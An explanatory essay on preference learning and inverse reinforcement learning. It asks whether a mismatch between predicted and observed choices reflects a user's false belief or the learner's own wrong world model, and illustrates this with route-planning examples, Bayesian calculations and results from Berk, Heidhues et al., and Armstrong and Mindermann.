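# Attributing a Mismatch to User Error or to the Preference Learner's Own Wrong Model

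## One surprising choice and the explanations for it

A preference learner is a system that infers what a person wants from what they do, such as which roads they drive, which of two answers they rate higher, or when they take hold of a robot's arm and move it. The learner needs a world model, a description of which outcomes follow from which actions, because an observer can infer a goal from an action only by knowing where the action leads. When the person does something the learner did not predict, the mismatch can come from the person's false belief or from a fault in the learner's world model, and an observer may be unable to tell which. This problem arises in robotics, route planning and AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

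A navigation assistant is learning a driver's preferences. Its map shows two routes from her home to her office, a short one over a bridge and a long one that avoids it. One morning she takes the long route. She may have missed the turn, or she may falsely believe that the bridge is closed. She may know that it is open but dislike bridges. Or the map may be out of date, and she knows that the bridge is closed.

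Wrong maps and false beliefs about roads are both common. In October 2026 several route planners had no record that the bridge at Papendrecht, in the Netherlands, was closed. RTV Papendrecht's *Pontjes niet in routeplanner* (2026) reported that Google Maps and Apple's maps failed to direct cyclists and walkers to the free ferries, and that navigation sometimes still led people over the bridge. To a learner relying on such a map, a cyclist heading for the ferry would have seemed to be making a needless detour. Loupia's *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (2026) reported that a month earlier, Google Maps had shown Scotland's A9 as closed when it was open. Acting on the false belief they got from the map, drivers turned off onto a single-track country road, and the traffic trapped residents of three Perthshire villages.

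### Reward, policy, dynamics

Most formal work on the subject describes the world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (where the driver is), a set of actions (which way she turns) and dynamics, T. The dynamics give the probability that taking an action in one state leads to a particular next state. A reward function, R, describes what a person wants by assigning a number to each step. The number might be lower for steps that lose time or cross a bridge. A policy describes what an agent does in each state, usually as a probability for each action.

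Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces the idea to Rudolf Kálmán's work on control in 1964.

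Real people are not optimal, so the learner needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward function and beliefs produce what they do. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name three that dominate the field. One assumes that the person always acts optimally. Another assumes that the person trades reward against keeping their actions varied. The third is Boltzmann rationality:

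P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it, if they choose well from then on. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021, *Human irrationality*). Under this model, people are less likely to make a mistake the more reward it would lose them.

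This model can account for a missed turn, but it does not separately represent what the driver believes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that noise cannot account for all the ways in which people fall short of optimal choice, and a false belief about the bridge is one example. A slip affects one morning's drive, whereas a driver who thinks the bridge is closed will take the long road every day until somebody tells her otherwise. Adjusting β does not capture that belief. Standard practice holds β fixed, while *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering it where cognitive biases are likely to distort people's judgments. A lower β makes the learner put less weight on the driver's choice, which may be sensible, but it does not identify what she thought she was choosing between. Chan, Critch and Dragan model the two defects separately.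 Noise changes how a simulated person picks among actions after valuing them, while optimism or an illusion of control changes the dynamics the person uses to value them.

### Three world models under one symbol

The dynamics sit inside the word "value". Written out, the value Q of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with the next state s′ drawn from T(· | s, a)

where E is the average over possible next states, V is the value of carrying on from s′, and γ is a discount on later rewards. There is one T in the formula. There are three in the story of the bridge:

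- T is the truth: whether a car can in fact cross.
- T_H is what the human believes about it.
- T_L is what the learner believes, here the assistant's map.

The driver can weigh her options only with T_H. The assistant uses T_L to predict and interpret her choices. T alone determines what happens when she reaches the river. A user error is a difference between T_H and T, and a learner error is a difference between T_L and T.

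| Explanation of the long road | What is going on | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| She missed the turn | All three world models agree | Suggest the bridge again tomorrow |
| She wrongly thinks the bridge is closed | T_H differs from T | Tell her that it is open |
| She dislikes bridges | All three agree; R counts against bridges | Offer the long road |
| The map is out of date | T_L differs from T | Follow her lead and correct the map |

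Standard IRL sets T, T_H and T_L equal, mostly without saying so. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, point out that earlier work assumed people calculate value using the true dynamics of the world (T_H = T). Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, call this the matched-dynamics assumption and say that researchers often make it unknowingly. The programmer introduces the other equality (T_L = T) by loading a map and treating it as the true environment.

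A well-known application to driving shows how natural the step is. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and fitted a reward function to their routes. It describes the structure of the road network as "known" and uses the same network to represent the drivers' knowledge, the learner's map and the city itself. That is a fair approximation for professional drivers in their own town, and the method beat the alternatives tested. Even so, its predicted route covered at least 90% of the distance actually driven in only 53% of the test trips. The global model in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, fitted to far more data, matched the driven route perfectly about half the time. Many of those misses must be harmless choices between roads of nearly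 equal merit. But such learners clearly face mismatches routinely, and neither paper sorts the misses by cause.

The Google researchers did find one learner error in Nottingham. A road that drivers preferred had a gate that nobody ever closed. Because of the gate, the map wrongly listed the road as private property and penalized it heavily, but drivers used it anyway. The fitted model compensated with a large positive reward on the gated stretch, and so recommended the right road. Drivers presumably don't value the gate itself, so the learner had recorded a fact about the road as a preference. If somebody later corrected the map without refitting the rewards, the extra reward would remain and draw traffic toward the gate. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) formalizes this kind of error for a learner that has to estimate part of the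 world's state. Errors in those estimates add their own term to the error in the learned reward, alongside the usual error from having too little data.

User errors can enter the learned reward in the same way. Shaheen and colleagues give the example of people who avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous, from which an agent may learn that people like long paths. They also tested whether beliefs about dynamics affect feedback, which earlier papers had mostly assumed. In their experiment, 211 participants helped a cartoon elf plan a walk to a cookie across a grid full of holes. Everyone had the same goal, but participants were randomly assigned to read either that the ground was stable or that tiles near the holes were slippery. They never saw the elf walk, so they could not correct their beliefs by watching it. The warning raised people's ratings of the risk near the holes,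 and people who saw more risk there gave feedback favouring paths that stayed farther away. This held whether they chose between two paths, dragged a path into a new shape or placed obstacles to make the elf replan. The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the risk ratings did not explain, so participants may have been partly following what the text implied. Almost all the participants came from one university, and the two messages were very blunt. The result is still strong evidence that T_H affects the feedback a learner receives.

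### The learner sees neither error

Measuring a user error requires T_H and T, and measuring a learner error requires T_L and T. The assistant has only T_L and a record of where the driver went. It can learn about T only through its map and new observations, and it has to guess the driver's beliefs, T_H, from her behaviour. It can therefore only compare its own map with its estimate of hers.

In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) had a robot follow a person through a house in which somebody had moved most of the objects. The robot keeps a map of where things are and estimates the person's map by working out which of the objects on its own map the person would have seen along the way. If the robot's map places an object too far from anywhere it estimates the person expects such an object, the robot counts the person as having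 an incorrect belief and may tell them so. The procedure has no category for a person who is right where the robot is wrong. Kolb and colleagues note that a robot with a poor map may misinform people, and they separately score the robot's map against the truth. But they can do this because a simulator supplies the truth, which a robot in somebody's kitchen would not have.

A mismatch can also go unseen when the learner and the user share the same error. On the A9 the map was wrong, the drivers believed it, and they did what a learner with that map would have predicted. T_L and T_H agreed with each other but differed from T, so no mismatch appeared. This could happen with any learner that also gives advice. The Google Maps model, for example, was learned from the trips of people who had navigation switched on. Even when a mismatch does appear, observing more behaviour may not reveal its cause,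 since Armstrong and Mindermann have proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from their errors.

### What inference needs and what action needs

Suppose the driver takes the long road to work because she thinks the bridge is closed, when it is open. To infer her reward, the assistant has to interpret her choice using the dynamics she believes in, T_H. If the bridge were closed, the long road would be the quickest route, so her choice is consistent with wanting to get there fast. Under the true dynamics, T, the same choice would count as evidence that she dislikes bridges. But to help her get to work fast, the assistant has to plan with T, because the quickest route is over the open bridge.

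Reddy and colleagues built a method around this division, for software that helps a person steer. From the user's control input and an estimate of the user's internal dynamics, the software works out which next state the user is trying to reach. It then executes the action a that minimises

D( T_H(s′ | s, user's action) ‖ T(s′ | s, a) )

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. So the user gets, as nearly as the real world allows, the result they expected from their own action. The method requires that the real dynamics be known in advance or learned separately. In a video game, where the experimenters control the physics, that is easy to grant. It also amounts to setting T_L equal to T, which rules out learner error before the first observation arrives.

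Requests made in words have the same structure. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose program stops with an error about a missing module and who asks an AI agent to reinstall the package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. The user's mistaken belief explains the request, but fixing the error depends on the actual state of the machine, so an agent that merely obeys will reinstall the package without fixing the error.

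The assistant should therefore correct a user who is wrong, or at least act on the truth, but defer to the user and update its map when the learner is wrong. Mistaking one error for the other does harm. An assistant that corrected a well-informed cyclist in Papendrecht would have sent her to a closed bridge, and one that deferred to the drivers leaving the A9 would have let them keep blocking the villages.

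Evidence from software work weighs against always deferring to users on the grounds that they know their own business. Ruan and colleagues examined real coding sessions and judged about 47% of user instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the task. Agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. Their benchmark does not support presuming by default that the user is mistaken, however, because the user's belief differs from the true state in every scenario, so a model is never penalised for that presumption.

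Some designs make a wrong diagnosis less harmful. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a person's false belief until the belief blocks what the person is doing, which spares them needless corrections. When a man cannot find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator. By going there itself, the robot also finds out whether its own belief was true before the man has to rely on it.

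Correcting a wrong world model is difficult because human feedback can make it worse. *RENEW* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose world model lets it teleport through the walls of a maze. A person asked which of two imagined paths they prefer may choose the one through the wall because it reaches the goal sooner. If the learner treats that choice as information about reward, the choice will reinforce its mistake. If asked instead which path is possible, the same person would reject the one through the wall. *RENEW* uses answers to this second question to train the dynamics model directly and leaves the reward unchanged.

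This reasoning assumes that the preference learner can revise its world model, but many cannot. An assistant with a fixed map cannot attribute the driver's choice of the long road to an out-of-date map, so it has to attribute the choice to a slip, a false belief, or a dislike of bridges.

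## How a fixed world model puts the error on the person

Suppose the assistant's map shows the bridge as open and nothing the driver does can change the map. To learn what she wants, the assistant tries out explanations of her behaviour. For each one, it calculates the likelihood, or how probable her choice would be if the explanation were true. In standard IRL, it uses the map to find the value of each route under a candidate reward function, then puts those values into the Boltzmann formula. A more elaborate learner also tries out candidate beliefs. It calculates the routes' values under those beliefs, then judges whether the beliefs are true by comparing them with the map. Both learners use the same map for every explanation.

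When the driver does something improbable, what the assistant changes depends on what its designers left free to vary. Let a trip cost the driver 1 over an open bridge and 3 by the long road, and suppose that she has taken the long road five mornings in a row. A learner that could adjust only one thing would reach one of these conclusions:

| What the learner can adjust | What it concludes |
|---|---|
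| The rationality coefficient, β | She picks a road at random |
| The reward function | She dislikes the bridge enough to make the detour worthwhile |
| Its estimate of her beliefs | She thinks the bridge is closed |
| Its own map | The bridge is closed |

Adjusting β gives such a harsh result because any β above zero makes the shorter bridge route the likelier choice, so β = 0 fits five long trips best. Shaheen and colleagues write that when a person has false beliefs about the dynamics and the method infers only a reward, the method is "forced to absorb this mismatch" into the reward. The same thing happens when the person is right and the map is wrong, because the likelihood depends on T_H and T_L but not on the true dynamics, T.

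Few preference learners can revise their own world model based on what people choose. *RENEW* comes close to this by training an agent's dynamics model on people's judgments about which imagined path is possible. It keeps the usual formula for learning from comparisons but replaces each path's reward with the log-probability that the dynamics model gives it, so a surprising answer changes the dynamics model. If people instead picked the path they liked, a learner built this way would make the opposite mistake and treat their preference as a fact about how the world works.

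### One driver, five mornings

Most learners can adjust several things at once, and Bayes' rule then sets how much weight each explanation gets. The learner starts with a prior for each explanation, which is its probability before any trips. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood of the trips under that explanation, then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior probabilities.

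Take β = 1, and let the bridge cost the driver 5 if she dislikes it, or if it is closed and she has to turn back. Someone who expects an open bridge and does not mind it will take the long road with probability

e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.12

For someone who dislikes the bridge, or who expects it to be closed, the probability is

e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.88

Now let the assistant doubt its map a little. It gives a prior of 85% to an ordinary driver, who knows that the bridge is open, does not mind it and sometimes slips. It gives 5% each to a false belief that the bridge is closed, a dislike of bridges, and a wrong map. If she takes the long road every morning, the probabilities change like this:

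| Explanation | Prior | After 1 trip | After 2 trips | After 5 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driver who slipped | 85% | 43% | 9% | 0.03% |
| False belief | 5% | 19% | 30% | 33% |
| Dislike of bridges | 5% | 19% | 30% | 33% |
| Wrong map | 5% | 19% | 30% | 33% |

After one odd trip, a slip is still the most likely explanation. After five it is not, because the model treats slips as independent and five in a row would be very unlikely. The other three explanations all give a long trip the same probability, 0.88, so they stay as equally likely as they were at the start. If the designers had given the wrong map a prior of 10%, it would have ended with half the probability instead of a third, on the same evidence. Among these three explanations, then, the designers' priors determine how the assistant divides the error between itself and this driver, and her trips alone can't change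 that. Trips by several people can, under assumptions that a later section works through.

How quickly the assistant rules out a slip depends on β. At β = 3, a single long trip would reduce the probability of a slip to about 1%, so the assistant would look for a standing cause after one missed turn.

### A prior of zero

If we set the prior for the wrong map to zero and share its 5% among the other explanations in proportion to their priors, the slip has a probability of 53% after one trip, and false belief and dislike have 23% each. After five trips, the slip's probability is negligible and the other two have half each. The wrong map stays at zero because Bayes' rule multiplies its zero prior by the likelihood.

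A prior of zero behaves differently from a very small one. Suppose the assistant had initially given a 0.1% probability to the map being wrong, and 5% each to false belief and dislike. After the five trips, the probability of a wrong map would be about 1%. Then a traffic bulletin reports that the bridge is closed, and such a bulletin is a thousand times more likely when a bridge is closed than when it is open. The probability of a wrong map rises from 1% to about 91%. With a prior of zero it stays at zero, and the assistant has to find another explanation for the bulletin as well as for the driver's behavior.

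Designers seldom explicitly assign zero probability to the map being wrong. They load a map, and the program has no variable that could represent an error in it. Uncertainty about other things does not help. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) makes this point about robots that keep a full probability distribution over what a person might want. Such a robot uses what people do to choose among its hypotheses, but never checks whether any of them is true.

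*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it farther from her body. The robot can learn about the arm's distance from the table but not its distance from her body, so if it learns from every push, it will interpret this one as a request about the table. The gap here is in the robot's list of possible rewards, not in its dynamics model, but the calculation is the same. The true explanation has zero probability and cannot gain any, so the push raises the probability of an explanation the robot can represent.

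### What more data does

A Bayesian learner with a wrong model generally does not notice the error, however long it watches. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that when the truth is not among the possibilities in the model, the posterior still becomes confined, under certain conditions, to a particular set of them. Which set depends on the model, on which possibilities the prior allows, and on the actual distribution of the data. The set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but it may contain several values when the model is wrong, and the posterior need not settle on one of them.

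Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) give a more general version in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, where the favoured possibilities are those closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of distance between distributions that Reddy and colleagues minimise. A learner with a wrong model therefore converges on the closest available model, even if that model is far from the truth.

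In the bridge example, suppose the bridge is closed at random on 70% of mornings and the driver always knows when it is. The assistant's map shows it as always open. The assistant considers two explanations for her choices, that she does not mind the bridge or that she dislikes it. She will take the long road on about 65% of mornings. Not minding the bridge predicts 12%, and disliking it predicts 88%. Both are wrong, but 88% is closer. Each long trip multiplies the odds in favour of dislike by e², about 7.4, and each trip over the bridge divides them by the same amount. Starting from even odds, twenty mornings with thirteen long trips leave the assistant about 160,000 to one in favour of a dislike that she does not have. Further mornings will make the assistant more certain without improving its predictions.

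If the bridge is closed on exactly half the mornings, the two explanations are equally far from the truth. The odds then keep rising and falling without ever settling, as Berk's result allows. In some months the assistant will be nearly certain that the driver dislikes bridges and in others nearly certain that she doesn't, though neither she nor the pattern of closures has changed.

In the earlier example, where the bridge was closed every day, the assistant had no such trouble, because a false belief and a dislike of bridges each predict the driver's behaviour perfectly. A learner with a wrong model of the world can therefore still predict the person well. The more freely the reward can vary, the easier it is for the learner to fit the behaviour without correcting the map. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that the Google Maps route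 model has 360 million parameters and was fitted to 110 million trips. With that many parameters, a learner can compensate for many map errors road by road, as Google's did at the gate in Nottingham.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* derives an extra error term that likewise depends on the accuracy of the learner's fixed dynamics model and does not change as people provide more comparisons. The result is an upper bound, so it does not prove that the error must persist, but it gives no reason to expect that more comparisons will remove it.

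### An agent that is certain about itself

Berk's theorem concerns an agent that only observes, but a navigation assistant also gives directions, which affect what it observes next. Economists have studied a case like this, in which the agent has a fixed false belief about itself.

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) considers someone who is certain that his ability is higher than it is, but who uses Bayes' rule correctly to learn about everything else from the results of his actions. In one example, he is on a team that does worse than he expects. Because he does not doubt his own ability, he concludes that his teammates are less able than he thought and takes over more of their work. This makes the results worse, and he thinks even less of his teammates.

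In one version of the model, average output is

a + φ − L(e − φ)

where a is the agent's ability, φ is the quality of his circumstances, e is his action, and L is a loss that grows as the action departs from what the circumstances call for. Set the true a and φ both to 0, let him be certain that a = 1, and let the loss be half the distance between e and φ. He begins with the right action, e = 0. He expects an output of 1 and on average gets 0. The only way he can account for this is to lower φ to −2/3. If he had to keep the same action, his belief would stop there. But he adapts his action to −2/3, which in truth does not suit the circumstances, and output falls to −1/3. He lowers φ again, to about −1.1. The process comes to rest at φ = −2, where he expects an output of −1 and gets it.

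So being able to act on what he learned made his belief three times as wrong. The size of the loss from a bad action also matters. If the loss is 0.9 of the distance instead of half, he settles at −10. Heidhues and colleagues prove in general, for the settings they study, that the more the right action matters, the further from it the agent ends up.

Once his beliefs settle, he sees no evidence that he is wrong. Average output matches his prediction, and Heidhues and colleagues show that the remaining noise also passes a test against its true distribution, even with unlimited data.

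A person who underrates himself does much less damage. With the same numbers but a believed ability of −1, he becomes too optimistic about his circumstances, acts on that, gets a worse result than he hoped and corrects himself. He ends up at +2/3 and loses a third of a unit. Even overconfidence does no harm in the long run when ability and circumstances affect output only through some combination of the two, such as the team's total ability. The agent then misjudges both parts but gets the total right, which is all he needs to act well. The Nottingham gate was harmless for a similar reason, since the route depended only on the sum of the map's penalty and the learned reward.

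The parallel with a preference learner is fairly close. The agent's certainty about his ability corresponds to the learner's certainty about its map, and his teammates correspond to the user. Heidhues and colleagues allow the ability variable *a* to stand for other things, including overly optimistic beliefs about the technology that produces the output. But unlike overconfidence, which always errs in the same direction, a map can be wrong in any direction. Whether an assistant's advice would make its misjudgment of the driver worse or better would depend on the error and on how she responded to the advice. In the model, a runaway misjudgment can occur with no flaw in the reasoning apart from the one fixed belief.

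Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested the theory on people. In the main condition, 171 men took an intelligence test and then repeatedly guessed a hidden number between −10 and 10. After each guess they saw a payoff that depended on the number, their guess and their test performance relative to others. They had tables for working back from the payoff to the number, so that poor arithmetic would not affect the result. Those who overrated their test performance guessed too low, and their guesses got worse with feedback. Their second, third and fourth guesses were on average about 3.7, 4.2 and 4.5 below the true number, though the change from the third to the fourth is too small on its own to be sure of. When feedback stopped depending on the later guesses, the pattern differed significantly, which supports the idea that acting on a wrong belief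 moves it further from the truth.

The effect was about 40% smaller than the theory predicts, and Götte and Kozakiewicz trace at least part of the gap to participants who changed their minds about their own ability. The share of participants with an accurate view of their performance rose from 7.6% before the task to 25% afterwards. In another condition, where the payoff depended on a stranger's test score, participants who had overrated the stranger were more willing to revise that opinion and made smaller errors. This is good evidence for the general mechanism, since the errors were smaller where people held the false belief less firmly. But the evidence comes from people, who can revise their false beliefs, while a program with a fixed world model cannot.

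### A worker skips a bin

The same gap can appear in a design with no learned reward, even when the designers have thought carefully about why people depart from a plan. In *OntoPret*, Ellis, Severyn and colleagues (2025) propose an ontology, a formal vocabulary with logical rules, that machines could use to interpret human behaviour. In one scenario, a worker and a robot on an assembly line collect parts for production kits. The robot has a task model listing the expected steps, and it monitors the worker to make sure the kit is correct.

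When the worker skips a bin, the robot classifies this as a deviation. The ontology's rules allow a deviation to support only one kind of interpretation, a contradiction of what the robot expected. Ellis and colleagues then list possible causes: the worker may have forgotten the part, wrongly believed that this kit did not need it, or skipped it on purpose to save time. The list draws on psychologist James Reason's standard classification of human error. It also closely matches the bridge example, with a slip, a false belief and something like a preference. But it leaves out the equivalent of the wrong map, an error in the robot's own model. Perhaps the factory dropped the part from this kit last week, the foreman told the workers, and nobody updated the robot.

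Before it acts, the robot checks the kit against its task model. If the model is out of date and still lists a part that no longer belongs in the kit, the check will confirm that the part is missing. The robot then classifies the omission as accidental or intentional, and it may fetch the part, remind the worker or, if it detects a safety risk, escalate. Fetching the part would introduce the kind of fault the robot is meant to prevent.

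When what the robot saw contradicts what it expected, either the person or the robot could be wrong, so OntoPret's vocabulary could accommodate a faulty task model. Ellis and colleagues mention using unexpected deviations to refine the machine's knowledge, but as future work. OntoPret's reasoning system has not been built yet, so no robot has misjudged a worker because of it. The design is still an example of how easily a sensible list of explanations can leave out the machine's own error.

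Some research puts the error on the robot instead. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot could use people's reactions to detect its own mistakes. They put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to fail occasionally, for example by not putting a cup under the machine. The 49 participants did react to errors, often by talking or laughing, but they also reacted to other people, their phones and their surroundings. This line of research defines a robot error as a mismatch between the robot's actions and the user's mental model of the interaction, so the robot is at fault even if the user expected something unreasonable. Designers can build in this assumption just as easily as the assumption that the user is at fault, and it too would be wrong some of the time.

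### Do learners blame the human?

A preference learner with a fixed world model never attributes a mismatch to that model, whatever the evidence. This follows from the learner's structure, so it doesn't need an experiment to establish it. The broader claim that preference learners tend to attribute mismatches to user error is about frequency and has to be tested by measurement.

In the calculation with the wrong map ruled out, half of the probability went to the driver disliking bridges. That is wrong about what she wants, but it attributes no error to her, so "blame" is not quite right either. Only a learner that can infer beliefs will conclude that she is mistaken. Adding beliefs to the model is the natural remedy for learners that misread confused people, but if the map stays fixed, it also gives the learner a new way to misread people whose information is better than its map. When the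 bridge is closed, a simpler assistant would infer that she dislikes bridges and offer her the long road, which is the right one, while an assistant that models beliefs may wrongly tell her that the bridge is open.

A low β can be read as a sign of the observer's ignorance as much as of the driver's unreliability. Rawat and Rust point out that economists have long used the same formula to infer preferences from choices. In the economists' reading, the person always chooses the best option, and the choices only look random because the observer cannot see everything the person takes into account. But this version treats the unseen part as a passing influence on what the person wants. If the driver can see that the bridge is closed and the observer cannot, the model will still record that fact about the world as a preference.

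The nearest thing to a measurement comes from simulation. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues simulated people with various biases moving around small grid worlds, and compared learners that assumed β = 1 with learners that fitted β to the person. Fitting β helped when the bias was short-sightedness or a fixation on the most intense moments. It did not help with optimism, a false belief about the dynamics, which they modelled by changing the transition probabilities the person plans with so that good outcomes seem more likely than they are. When the optimism or pessimism was strong, the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour badly with every reward function they tried. A learner that knew the true form of the bias did better.

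This shows that β does not safely account for a difference in world models. They also found that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low, because an overconfident learner treats people's mistakes as firm evidence of what they want. In all these runs, however, the learner had the correct dynamics, and only the optimistic and pessimistic simulated people planned with incorrect ones. Since T does not enter the likelihood, a learner with a wrong world model should have similar trouble with a well-informed person, but that is an inference and not one of their results. Their way of fitting β could make this worse, because it involves asking people to pursue a known goal and measuring how well they do, and a learner with a wrong model would judge them by the wrong standard. The experiment by Shaheen and colleagues showed that people's beliefs affect their feedback, which is a different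 question. Neither study measures how often a learner with a wrong model attributes the error to a person who is right.

When the map is right, a fixed map is an advantage, because the learner correctly attributes the error to the person and doesn't rewrite good information because somebody was confused. In the bridge example, the assistant that could doubt its map had a drawback: it gave a one-third probability to the map being wrong even if the map was perfect. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how often maps are to blame. With the priors used above, one persistent detour in three comes from a wrong map, and an assistant with a fixed map misjudges every one of them. If the true figure were one in a hundred, the assistant with a fixed map would be right 99 times out of 100, and the one that split its suspicion evenly would distrust its map far too much.

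The figure also varies from place to place and from week to week. Before the bridge at Papendrecht closed, a cyclist heading for the ferry probably liked the ferry. After it closed, while route planners still showed it as open, the same detour was much more likely to mean that the map was wrong.

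## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

The learner could not tell from the driver's five trips whether the cause was a false belief, a dislike of bridges or a wrong map, because all three predicted the same trips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no record of behaviour, however long or varied, is enough to infer what someone wants unless the learner also assumes something about how people get from what they want to what they do.

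### A planner and a reward

They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, here limited to values between −1 and 1. The planner p is a function that maps a reward function to a policy. It contains everything between wanting and doing, including habits, biases, false beliefs and the limits of a person's reasoning. For example, if a driver wants a quick trip but wrongly thinks the bridge is closed, the driver's planner turns that wish into taking the long road. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

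For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. So behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function.

The learner in this theorem knows what the person would do in every state, and it knows the environment, including the true dynamics. It can already predict every action, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. Other ambiguities in IRL are milder. Some are harmless, such as the fact that doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged. Watching an optimal person in enough different environments removes others. Observing more environments need not remove this ambiguity, because without assumptions about the planner, what it does in one environment implies nothing about what it does in another.

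### Three absurd explanations that fit

Suppose that the driver has a single choice, bridge or long road, and always takes the long road. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs, which fit any policy perfectly. In her case they come out like this:

| Planner | Reward for bridge | Reward for long road | What an assistant maximising R would advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns "long road" whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Either road |
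| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 0 | 1 | The long road |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | 0 | −1 | The bridge |

Under the indifferent planner, the driver wants nothing and takes the long road by rote. The greedy planner chooses the road with the higher reward. The long road has a reward of 1 and the other road 0, so she takes the long road because she wants to. In the general construction, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else, so even a driver who misses her turn is taken to have wanted to miss it. The anti-greedy planner chooses the road with the lower reward. The long road now has a reward of −1 and the other road 0, so she drives the long road every day even though she hates it.

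An assistant that adopted the greedy pair would never find the user mistaken, while one that adopted the anti-greedy pair would find her mistaken every time she acted. Her behaviour is equally consistent with both pairs and with the explanation most people would give, that she is in a hurry and thinks the bridge is closed.

An assistant that knows nothing about R might still hope to find a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever she wants. The regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy for R:

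Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R)

where V\* is the value of the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals, which implies that for any policy π the assistant follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Under some reward function, the assistant's regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Changing the sign of a reward function R changes the sign of every policy's value, so the best policy for R is the worst one for −R. The assistant's regrets under R and −R therefore add up to the difference in value between the best policy and the worst, so at least one of them must be at least half that difference.

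On the two roads, the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that always recommends the bridge could incur all of it, since she may value the long road at 1 and the bridge at −1. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no other strategy can reduce it further.

### Would a preference for simplicity help?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not let a learner rule out the anti-greedy driver, even though nobody would take that explanation seriously. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the thing in question. A preference for simplicity does get around many other theorems of this type. For example, no method of prediction beats any other without assumptions, but a mild preference for simple patterns is enough to make prediction possible again.

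Applying p to R produces the policy for any compatible pair, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The degenerate pairs are hardly longer than that program. The indifferent pair needs the policy, an instruction to return it and a blank reward. The greedy pair needs the policy, a search for the action with the largest reward and a rule that gives 1 to whatever the policy does. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs to the greedy pair. All three are therefore within a small constant of the shortest compatible pair. The constant depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed to encode the correct pair as the single symbol 0, so the result is limited to languages that can express these few operations briefly.

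Even if a learner bans the three degenerate pairs, it can still negate both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R). Negating the explanation of the driver in a hurry gives a woman who wants to arrive as late as possible, thinks the bridge is closed, and picks the road that serves her wish worst. She also takes the long road, because she expects that turning back at the closed bridge would make her even later. An assistant that believed this about her would look for the slowest route to her office.

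The two pairs are close in length but may not be equal. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, a difference of ten bits makes the shorter pair about a thousand times as likely. The theorem bounds the difference but doesn't determine which pair is shorter, so a learner could favour the wrong pair by a thousand to one.

For the remaining step, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and they argue for this informally. A correct pair has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In an experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a correct planner would have to reproduce that difference. It would also have to distinguish biases from tastes, and people draw that line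 differently across cultures and sometimes from one day to the next. Nobody has found a simple rule for drawing it, despite a very long search.

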